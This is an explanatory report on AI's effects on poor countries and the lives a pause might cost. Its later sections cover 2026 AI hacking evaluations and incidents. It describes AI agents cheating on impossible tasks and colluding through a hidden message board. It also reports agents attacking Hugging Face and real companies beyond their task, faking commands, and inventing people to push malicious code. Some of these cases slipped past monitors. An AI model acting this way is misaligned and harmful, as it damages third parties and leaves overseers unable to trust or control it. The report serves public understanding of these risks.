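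AI also threatens fewer jobs in these countries, because more people there work with their hands. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) gives these estimates for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code:

| Share of existing jobs | Developing economies | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| At risk of automation | 4.5% | 14.2% |
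| AI could make meaningfully more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |

The report's foreword puts the share of jobs at risk of automation higher, at under a tenth in developing economies and over a third in high-income ones, but the ratio is similar. *Can AI do in a decade what might otherwise take a century?*, which introduces an interview with the report's director, Gaurav Nayyar, puts the risk close to zero in many low-income countries.

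The low risk comes with a smaller benefit, because a country with few office jobs has few for AI to improve. About 57 per cent of workers in low-income countries are in agriculture and only a third are in services, according to Deena Mousa's essay *AI won't be the next leapfrog miracle*. In high-income countries, 3 per cent are in farming and about 74 per cent are in services.

Job losses may also come before the gains. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, a background study for the report by the World Bank and the International Labour Organization found that workers whose jobs AI could automate tend to be online already, while many of those it could help lack reliable internet. The risk of losing jobs first is clearest in call centers and back offices. The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, warns that AI could close off a promising route to middle-class work. Karthik Tadepalli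 (2026), in *Six takes on AI and global development*, thinks countries can no longer grow by exporting such services, but adds that few could have copied India's success with them anyway.

Many places also lack basic infrastructure and literacy. In 2024, 32 per cent of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68 per cent had no consistent internet access. About 89 per cent of the region's ten-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text. By April 2025, nearly a quarter of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 per cent in low-income countries. The gap is wider across whole populations, because 2.2 billion people are offline, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026).

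The World Bank advises most countries to adopt cheap existing tools, then adapt them to local conditions, and leave building frontier models for later. It especially favors "small AI", which does a narrow task on ordinary devices. One such program, Nuru, works offline on a phone and diagnosed diseased leaves more accurately than agricultural advisers did. In Ghana, a mathematics tutor that works by text message cost about $5 per student.

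Adapting these tools takes considerable work. An AI system trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests in Nigeria. Another, which checks for eye damage from diabetes, rejected more than 20 per cent of nurses' photographs because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images.

The World Bank hopes AI can do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, but it reports few signs so far that AI is speeding up growth or improving services on a large scale. Only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

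The World Bank expects rich countries to gain more at first. On current trends, AI could raise long-term growth this decade from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent a year in developing countries and from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent in high-income ones, according to Realtid's *Världsbanken*, a Swedish report. After ten years at those rates, AI would have raised output by about 8 per cent in developing countries and 26 per cent in rich ones. Developing economies would still grow faster than rich ones, but they would catch up much more slowly than without AI.

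Other institutions are more pessimistic. The United Nations Development Programme warns in *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, as the steam engine did, unless governments act to share its benefits. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund conclude in *The Global Impact of AI* (2025) that low-income countries will probably gain less growth from AI than advanced economies, even with better preparation and better access to the technology.

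### A simulation of the income gap

*Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* (Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren, 2026) simulates how AI might change the gap between rich and poor countries. Its model divides workers into three groups. Some have skills that become more valuable with AI, such as management, expert judgment and local knowledge. Others do work that AI can replace, such as translation, customer service or routine programming. The rest have little exposure to AI, often because they do low-skilled manual work. Poor countries have relatively few workers in the first group, so the same amount of AI adds less to their output.

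The price of AI makes this worse, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), an Argentine account of the paper. If the supply of AI is limited, the firms that earn the most from it will pay the most for it. Suppose a month of work by an AI agent costs $500. It might earn an American accounting firm an extra $2,000, but a firm in Malawi, with fewer and poorer clients, only $300. Only the American firm would buy it, although both can get it online. The more the American firm and its competitors buy, the longer the price stays above $300.

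The economists ran the model under many combinations of assumptions, and in about half of them the income gap between advanced and developing countries widened by at least 40 per cent. In the optimistic combinations, developing countries acquired the skills that go with AI, the technology spread quickly, and these countries caught up faster than before. The share of bad outcomes depends on which combinations the economists chose to include, so it does not mean there is a 50 per cent chance of a much wider gap.

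The paper also tested remedies for the widening gap. e15's *Nerovnost není chudoba*, a Czech column about the paper, reports that subsidizing computing power for poorer economies was extremely inefficient, and that the gap kept widening even with transfers of 5 per cent of rich countries' GDP every year. Only the faster spread of knowledge, management practices and technology from abroad made a real difference.

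This pattern makes sense given the model's assumptions. Cheap computing power does little for a firm without people who can use it well, and a transfer raises people's income without making them more productive. The transfers are also politically unlikely, since 5 per cent of GDP is more than ten times what rich countries give in aid. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* notes that large, sustained transfers from rich countries to poor ones have little precedent.

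The weakest assumption may be that AI stays scarce. Infobae reports that the price of AI as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, fell by a factor of 1,000 in three years, while electricity took a century to become that much cheaper. If last year's model is good enough for a clinic in Malawi, it matters less to the clinic that American firms are bidding up the price of the newest one.

### Inequality and poverty

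Tyler Cowen raised a different objection, that the gloomy result comes from peculiar assumptions, not data. He pointed out that in the model, AI makes legal services in Africa much cheaper but does nothing for farm productivity. This is a serious omission because more than half of workers in low-income countries farm. According to the World Bank, AI weather forecasts helped some farmers in the Indian state of Telangana save as much as $560 each. The e15 column adds that demand for cheap legal advice is unlikely to run out soon in places where most people can't afford a lawyer.

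The column also objects to treating a wider gap as a failure, because inequality is not the same as poverty. Suppose the average income is $60,000 in a rich country and $3,000 in a poor one, a ratio of 20 to 1. If the gap means this ratio, a 40 per cent increase makes it 28 to 1, which could happen in very different ways:

| What happens | Rich country | Poor country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $60,000 | $3,000 | 20 |
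| Both gain, the rich country more | $126,000 | $4,500 | 28 |
| Only the rich country gains | $84,000 | $3,000 | 28 |
| The poor country loses | $67,200 | $2,400 | 28 |

Someone who cares mainly about poverty would welcome the first change and try to prevent the last. The column predicts that nearly everyone will gain in absolute terms, and there is some historical support for this. Between 1870 and 1990, income per person rose even in countries such as Chad and Ethiopia, but by only 60 per cent, compared with about 775 per cent in the United States. The ratio of American incomes to theirs therefore grew more than fivefold.

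A wider gap can still hurt poor people directly if richer buyers outbid them for AI services or hire away their doctors. The outcome in the last row could also occur in a country that loses its call centers before AI has helped its farms.

The gap could become much larger if AI speeds up growth in the richest countries. *Catch-up growth after AI* (2026), a technical note by Rafael Latham-Proença for the funder Coefficient Giving, models poorer economies that automate a fixed number of years after the richest ones. If a country is always 30 years behind and the leaders grow by 2 per cent a year, their incomes are 1.8 times as high as the follower's. If the leaders grow by 10 per cent a year, the ratio eventually reaches about 17, although the follower is by then growing by 10 per cent too. Shortening the delay by one year would then raise the follower's income by 10 per cent instead of 2,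 so it is worth spending more to spread AI when it advances faster.

In a later post, *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (2026), Latham-Proença argues that poor countries should get their own AI-enhanced machines rather than rely on shares in AI companies or money emigrants send home. Tadepalli cites self-driving tractors, crop-spraying drones and warehouse robots as examples, and thinks the biggest barrier is paying for them. The proposal is close to the remedy that worked in the simulation, because the machines would have productive knowledge built in.

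Most of this is theory. *What will AI do to global inequality?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that speculation is outpacing research and that empirical work can only study the past. The models show what the answer depends on, but not which row of the table is most likely.

### From discovery to treatment

Poor countries could also benefit from medicines that AI helps scientists discover. The best-known forecast of this kind is from Dario Amodei, who wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, enough to prevent or cure most major diseases. He starts counting those 5 to 10 years when AI is better than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work for days or weeks without help.

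Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a good test of how much time AI saves. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target in the body and to design the molecule. This work took about 18 months and produced a candidate in February 2021. The first patient in the Phase 3 trial, normally the last trial before approval, received a dose on September 9, 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. Testing would then have lasted about nine years, six times as long as the discovery, so even if AI had found the molecule in a day, patients would get the drug only 18 months sooner.

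Those nine years are not unusual. BIO, a trade group for biotechnology companies, studied drug trials from 2011 to 2020 and found that successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years to go from first human trial to approval. Of the drugs that entered human trials, 7.9 per cent succeeded. AI could help a good deal by raising that rate. If it doubled the rate, the same trials would produce twice as many medicines, even if none arrived sooner.

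Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a benefit. They can test a very effective drug on fewer. He cites the COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators authorized within a year. But the virus was spreading so fast that researchers could quickly see whether vaccinated people fell ill less often. Researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease have to wait to see whether healthy people develop symptoms, and better AI can shorten that wait only if scientists find an early sign that reliably predicts the disease.

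A survey of 637 American and British scientists by Codreanu and colleagues (2026), published in *AI in Science*, suggests that as AI makes the early stages of research easier, later stages such as testing are already holding up progress. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, though nobody checked their estimates. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. The scientists were not all medical researchers, but the World Bank expects the same problem in medicine, where a company that discovers drugs with AI may not have the capacity to test them in people.

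Poor countries often wait years for a new drug or vaccine after it is approved. Combinations of drugs made HIV survivable in rich countries from 1996, but at the end of 2003 only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking them. The final trial of the first malaria vaccine ended in 2014, and the first routine national vaccination program to use it began in Cameroon ten years later.

New medicines can reach poorer countries much sooner when someone pays for them. American regulators approved lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV, in June 2025. The first doses reached Eswatini and Zambia that November because donors had arranged to buy them. Amodei guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. That would require many more efforts like this one.

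Aid, however, has recently been falling. According to allAfrica's *With Child Deaths Projected to Rise for the First Time This Century* (2025), 4.6 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024. The Gates Foundation's annual Goalkeepers Report modeled the effect of cuts to global health funding and projected that these deaths would rise by just over 200,000 in 2025. Bill Gates (2025), in *2025 Goalkeepers Report*, writes that it is especially devastating when a child dies of a disease that people know how to prevent.

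### What one year's delay would cost

The number of lives lost because of a one-year pause in frontier AI can be written as

lives lost = D × s × r × d

where

- D is the number of deaths in the world each year, about 62 million
- s is the share of those deaths that stronger AI could eventually prevent and nothing else would
- r is the share of the people at risk whom the new treatments would reach
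- d is how many years later the treatments arrive because of the pause

The formula assumes that a pause delays everything without changing how treatments spread. Suppose a medicine would save 100,000 people in its first year, 200,000 in its second and 300,000 in every year after that. A year's delay would mean 100,000 more deaths in each of the first three years and none afterward. The total of 300,000 equals one year of the full benefit, and this would be true however gradually the medicine spread.

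The formula also assumes that the number of deaths stays the same and that every prevented death counts equally. It leaves out pain, disability, income and any harm that stronger AI might do.

| | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths each year (D) | 62 million | 62 million |
| Preventable only with stronger AI (s) | 50% | 5% |
| People whom the treatments reach (r) | 80% | 50% |
| Delay caused by a one-year pause (d) | 12 months | 3 months |
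| Lives lost | 24.8 million | About 390,000 |

These values are illustrations, not forecasts. The high estimate suits someone who broadly agrees with Amodei. The low estimate suits someone who expects a few important new medicines and thinks that trials, factories and hospitals hold up progress more than a shortage of ideas does. The high figure is 64 times the low one. Disagreement about s accounts for a factor of ten, and the length of the delay accounts for a factor of four.

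Even the low estimate is more than 1,000 deaths a day, so supporters of a pause should account for the deaths that waiting would cause. But a pause may also prevent deaths by reducing the chance of human extinction. With about 8.2 billion people alive, it would prevent more deaths than it caused on the high estimate if it reduced that chance by more than about 0.3 percentage points, or 1 in 330. On the low estimate, a reduction of about 1 in 21,000 would be enough. Bostrom's models require a larger reduction because they allow for survivors living 1,400 years. If rivals keep going and the pause makes nobody safer, it would cause deaths without preventing any.

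Counting years of life lost instead of deaths would make child deaths in poor countries a much larger part of the problem. A child saved from malaria might live another 60 years, while an 85-year-old saved from heart disease might live another five. Preventing child deaths in poor countries depends least on new inventions.

### Stronger models or better delivery

Young children in sub-Saharan Africa die at fifteen times the rate of those in rich countries, so lowering their death rate to the rich-country level would prevent 14 of every 15 of these deaths. Rich countries reached that level with existing medicine, clean water, good food and higher incomes, so very little of the difference is due to missing scientific knowledge. New inventions could still help by making protection cheaper or easier to deliver. A malaria vaccine that needed only one dose, for instance, would reach children whose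 parents can't keep returning to a clinic.

In *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, Björkegren distinguishes information from intelligence. Language models from around 2024 are good at retrieving existing knowledge, and people in poor countries already use them for health, farming, business and education. His study of about 500 teachers in Sierra Leone, which he discussed at an event hosted by OpenAI, shows why these existing models can be valuable even with a poor connection. An average web page used about 2.5 megabytes of data. A chatbot's plain-text answer uses a tiny fraction of that, so a teacher who can't afford to browse the web may be able to afford a chatbot.

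Björkegren asks whether more advanced AI systems, which can do whole jobs, will let poor countries skip the stage of human knowledge work or leave them behind. The answer may depend on physical machines, because software that replaces an analyst does little for a farming village, while a cheap robot that weeds and harvests could do a lot. Such a robot probably needs better AI than exists today, so a halt would delay this benefit.

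Some obstacles would remain however capable the model. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development?* considers three traditional explanations of why countries stay poor: geography (including disease, heat and poor soil), bad government, and the failure to develop export industries. AI can already help with geographic problems by forecasting weather and diagnosing disease, and stronger AI might produce better vaccines and crops. It can do much less about bad government. As the e15 column puts it, even the best language model can't establish the rule of law where the courts serve corrupt politicians.

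Much of the benefit available to the poorest people in the next few years therefore depends on delivery, which requires electricity, phones, local languages, and staff who use the tools. Getting staff to use them was the difficulty in both Kenya's clinics and Tennessee's schools. The benefits that depend most on stronger models are cures for diseases that nobody can yet treat well, such as Alzheimer's, and machines that do physical work. Poor countries need these too, since their people also get cancer and grow old, but would usually be among the last to receive them.

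### Whether the poorest pay for slowing down

Opponents of a pause argue that it would hurt the poorest people most. Gill comes close to this view when he writes that nothing else on the horizon offers developing economies as much as AI does, at a time when development progress is at a 75-year low. He also advises these countries to leave worrying about human extinction to richer ones. That advice is reasonable for a health ministry deciding whether to buy a diagnostic tool, but it is a poor argument against a pause, because extinction would also kill people in poor countries, who have had almost no say in whether anyone takes the risk.

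Plan A, by the AI Futures Project, claims that current AI systems could drive years of growth even without better ones. The history of technology gives this some support. The steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity about 40 and the internet about 20. Factories had to change their layouts before electricity made them much more productive, and offices needed years to reorganize around computers. AI is spreading faster, and around one in five small firms that the World Bank surveyed in six developing economies already uses chatbots. But these firms mostly use them for searching, writing and translation, so even they have a lot left to gain from current models.

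The claim is most convincing for the countries that use AI least, and much less so for a patient who needs a drug that nobody has invented. Its strength also depends on what a halt prohibits. The price of GPT-3's level of ability fell so quickly partly because researchers found more efficient methods. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would restrict much of that research, and a plan that also limited the supply of chips would keep AI scarce. In Björkegren and colleagues' simulation, scarce AI goes to rich countries. Such a halt could permit today's models and still leave many poor users unable to afford them. Plan A would harm poor users' access less, because companies would keep building data centers.

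Plan A would keep the weights of new models secret for safety reasons, which could also limit who benefits from AI. The World Bank's advice to adapt AI relies heavily on models that anyone can download and modify, and the share of notable new models released this way has been falling since 2020. Under Plan A, developers in Nairobi or Dhaka could still modify existing models, but they would depend on foreign companies for better ones.

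Slower AI development could also help poor countries by giving them time to connect schools, train staff and collect data in local languages before the next wave of automation, but only if someone paid for the work. In 2025, while AI companies were quickly improving their models, donors were cutting health budgets, and those cuts were projected to cause 200,000 more child deaths. That is about half the low estimate of the deaths that a one-year pause in AI would cause.

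## What safety tests and incident reports show

Whether a pause would be worth the lives lost because of it depends partly on how well companies and governments already find and contain AI's dangers. In 2026 the British government tested how well frontier models can hack, and models undergoing similar tests elsewhere broke into the systems of real companies.

### Hacking tests from April to December

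The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and has AI agents try to break into them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a network called The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the attack. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the network had no active defenses.

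AISI also estimates the longest hacking task that models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first rate means almost threefold growth in a year and the second almost sixfold. Later models were ahead of both trends.

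AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organizations on computer security, helped review the design. AISI had planted a route to the target in its earlier networks, but in this one the models had to discover their own. Their goal was to take control of a fictional company's research systems. AISI published the results on December 1:

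| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. OpenAI had already said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. For hacking, OpenAI defines that level partly as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

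Some of the conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that nobody was watching for intruders, one standard Windows protection was off, and the software lacked recent security updates. A configuration error also gave the models access to internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords. The error may partly explain why the network fell sooner than AISI expected.

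Other conditions may have made the test harder. AISI thinks a bigger budget, better tools or a human guide could improve the models' results, and the NCSC thinks many real networks are less secure than the simulated one. But Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. He added that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

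### What a test without safeguards measures

AISI ran these tests with the models' safeguards against hacking turned off. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) therefore cautions that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use, where filters and monitoring are in place. The results better indicate what the models could do without those protections, for example inside a company before release or after being stolen.

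The protections make a large difference. OpenAI reports that in its tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. At Astra's refusal rate, someone who tried 20 times would succeed at least once 83 per cent of the time, if every attempt had the same independent chance. But a long attack needs many requests to succeed, and OpenAI puts stricter limits on accounts it considers risky, so the refusal rate alone is not enough to work out how often a whole attack would succeed.

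Outsiders have also tested safeguards. In December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from Britain's technology department (DSIT), reported that the safeguards on every system the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested could be bypassed in some way. But the time AISI's testers needed to find a jailbreak that worked on almost any request had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, a considerable improvement. Two months later, AISI announced an automated technique for finding such jailbreaks in the best-defended systems.

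Safeguards are weakest on models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards. In July 2026 AISI found that the leading downloadable models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, people will be able to download a model with something like Astra's hacking ability around the middle of 2027. AISI cautioned that its finding did not show whether downloadable models would match the most recent jumps in closed models' hacking ability.

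Criminals are already using weaker models. The NCSC has seen a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, some using cheap downloadable models, according to *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, a report in Brazil's O Liberal. Some attacks breached systems or put services out of action. The attackers exploited known weaknesses, but AI let them work faster and more persistently at low cost.

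### Whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology

Success in the hacking tests is easy to measure because the agent either reaches the target or fails. Biology is harder to test because a model can give good advice to someone who lacks the skill to follow it. DSIT's summary of AISI's work reports that AI systems outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they once could not have done. The second finding is more relevant to weapons, but the summary does not quantify it.

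A convincing trial would randomly give some novices a model and others only the internet, then have both groups do harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. Suppose one novice in 100 would finish without AI and two in 100 with it. AI would have doubled the number of capable people, but researchers would need more than 2,000 novices in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Smaller trials can test separate steps, such as growing cells, but researchers then have to estimate how often a person who improves at each step would complete the whole process.

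In October 2026, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of downloadable models that work with proteins is an effective biological safeguard, but further training may undo it.

### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The most serious incident of 2026 began in July, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software using one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other, but it let them install software through a shared internal service.

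METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, reports that some 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were probably impossible by the permitted method. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave each other messages in the shared service. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and some sacrificed their own tasks to get information for the others.

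About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out the answers but expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained them. The software did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, then took part anyway. Of the 533 agents already using the message board, more than 90 per cent joined and a few refused. At least 7 per cent of the records METR examined also contained faked actions, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. These were small experiments. In the cases METR saw, every agent that explained why it wanted to alter its records wrote that it wanted to fool the scoring software, not people. But one agent used stolen login details to propose a malicious change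 to private code on Hugging Face and gave it an innocent-looking description, which METR calls plainly deceptive.

METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long records, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model, to read most of them. The same model had run about 5 per cent of the agents involved, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. An internal research model had run the other agents, but the investigators could not query it because OpenAI had cut off access.

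METR did not assess the damage, so the account comes mostly from OpenAI. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained limited private data. They also gained control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected, but agents compromised login details on four platforms besides Hugging Face, according to The Decoder.

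Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams had noticed the agents' messages and forbidden internet access in late May, during training, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Engineers rebuilt the shared service, which also wiped the message board, but agents had a new one running by July 8.

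Three things had gone wrong at OpenAI:

- **Model behavior.** Training had rewarded some elaborate cheating, and the agents rarely gave up on an impossible task.
- **Test set-up.** The shared service had unknown security flaws, and OpenAI had left off many of the protections it uses in its products.
- **Monitoring.** OpenAI had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests.

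OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this kind of test. Both findings are encouraging, but OpenAI made them after it knew what had happened, and it had used the incident to improve some of its monitors.

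OpenAI restricted access to the research model and paused part of the training of its latest models. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August. The company now requires monitoring when it tests its more capable models with tools. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Anthropic's four cases

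OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. It found three intrusions in July and a fourth in August. All four had happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Each time, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a configuration error.

| Model | What it did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
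| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abandon its task | Anthropic found the case about seven months later |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | It reached several hundred rows of real data and recognized that the company was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package | Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used one company's login details to get into its database |
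| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company | It stopped when it recognized that the target was real |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, treated the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and Anthropic thought they had believed it. Neither of the first two affected companies that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion.

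By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless, reasoning in a biased way that justified continuing the attack. Its researchers had rerun the model from points partway through the attack and edited the evidence it received. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognize a real system.

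Anthropic also reran the most reassuring case, in which a research model had stopped its attack. The model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the original outcome may have been lucky. In the four cases, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task.

Anthropic also tested which safeguards would have caught the attacks. Its new monitors that can block actions in real time caught them reliably, and the filters on a released model would have blocked all three cases it studied closely. Another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's reasoning, which wrongly treated the environment as simulated. A safeguard that relies on a model's explanation can therefore repeat the model's mistake.

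Since then Anthropic has tightened monitoring, isolated its tests more carefully and set requirements for outside partners. In a simulated version of the attack, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models always wrote first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test cannot show what they would do to a real target.

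### The testers' own incident

AISI had an incident too. In late July, it ran 122 hacking tests and deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorized actions that agents took against real people and organizations in ten runs. Nine of those runs involved Mythos 5, about one in five of its 43 runs. In the worst run, the agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it.

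The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the first alert, although the behavior had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security software that detected unusual traffic, because AISI had no system monitoring the tests as they ran. It is now adding one and will require a reason for giving any test internet access.

The dates show how slowly the organizations running these tests noticed what their models were doing:

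| Incident | Unauthorized activity began | Organization noticed | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | July 10 | July 19, traced to Hugging Face on July 20 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems |
| Anthropic's first three cases | April at the earliest | July 24 | A search of old records |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | Preparing records for METR |
| AISI's tests | July 25 | July 28 | An alert about unusual traffic |

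### Three readings of the same record

These tests and incidents offer considerable support to people who favor managing specific risks. The known damage was small for attacks on this scale, and nobody is known to have been hurt. The causes were mostly ordinary problems that engineers know how to fix, such as open internet connections, impossible tasks and monitors that nobody had switched on. The tests also gave the NCSC reason to warn British organizations before models like Astra become free to download. Anthropic wrote in July that it felt "cautious optimism" that better monitoring and controls could overcome this type of risk.

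But the damage was limited partly by luck. Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, and AISI admits that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough".

Supporters of a halt see these as warnings before a larger failure. OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot", and the incidents helped prompt that autumn's calls for a slowdown. The people closest to the models were repeatedly surprised. AISI expected Zero Energy to last longer, and Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave. A more capable model might hide its actions well enough that nobody could investigate afterward.

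The record contains less evidence that such a model would pursue goals of its own. Most of the agents were trying to pass a test, however recklessly. A ban on new training would not by itself have prevented the cases involving existing models, such as Opus 4.7, because companies would still have run them. It would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face if the ban had begun before OpenAI trained the research model.

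People who prioritize steering could object that these tests measure dramatic failures and miss many of the harms people already experience. A hacking test, for example, would not detect a hiring program that rejects qualified applicants. AISI studies some everyday subjects, including fraud, political misinformation and AI's effect on productivity at work, but its best-known results concern attacks.

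Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blames the expected rise in attacks on weaknesses that organizations have tolerated for too long, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. Under a steering approach, governments could respond to the hacking results differently, by paying for AI that finds and repairs those weaknesses in hospitals and public services that can't afford security teams. That would reduce a present harm, but it would do little about a model that its own developer can't control.

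### Evidence that would separate the readings

The most useful test of risk management would measure how quickly the new monitoring catches the next problem. Outside evaluators could secretly run agents that misbehave in harmless ways, then measure how many the company catches and how long it takes. AISI already stress-tests some companies' internal monitors. If the monitors caught nearly all such agents within minutes, including those that gave persuasive excuses, the incidents of 2026 would look like early mistakes. The argument for stopping or slowing development would be much stronger if capable models often got past monitors that were working as intended.

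The evidence so far conflicts on whether models behave better as they become more capable. Anthropic's newer models did better than Mythos 5 in its simulation, but AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Developers can train a model to do well on a published test, so the comparison needs tests that developers have not seen, in settings where the model has no good reason to think its actions are harmless.

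Whether this evidence supports steering AI toward social goods depends on how the damage from hacking compares with the damage from other uses of AI. Hacked companies usually find out eventually that something happened, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision. To make the comparison, regulators would have to audit hiring, lending and benefits systems and estimate how many people those systems wrongly turn away. Without those figures, a count of reported incidents will make hacking look like a larger share of AI's harm than it is.

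## Past moratoria and recent attempts to slow AI

After the intrusions of 2026, AI companies held back some models and suspended some training, usually for a few weeks. Scientists and governments have stopped research in other fields for longer. Two moratoria in biology and the long delay of a genetically modified crop help show what makes a stop last and what harm it can cause.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

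In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to do this with a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents, but postponed the experiment after colleagues warned that the bacteria might spread to people. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Other work with recombinant DNA could continue.

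The letter had no legal force, yet scientists seem to have complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to replace the moratorium, then seven months old, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued detailed rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the work proved safer than people had feared.

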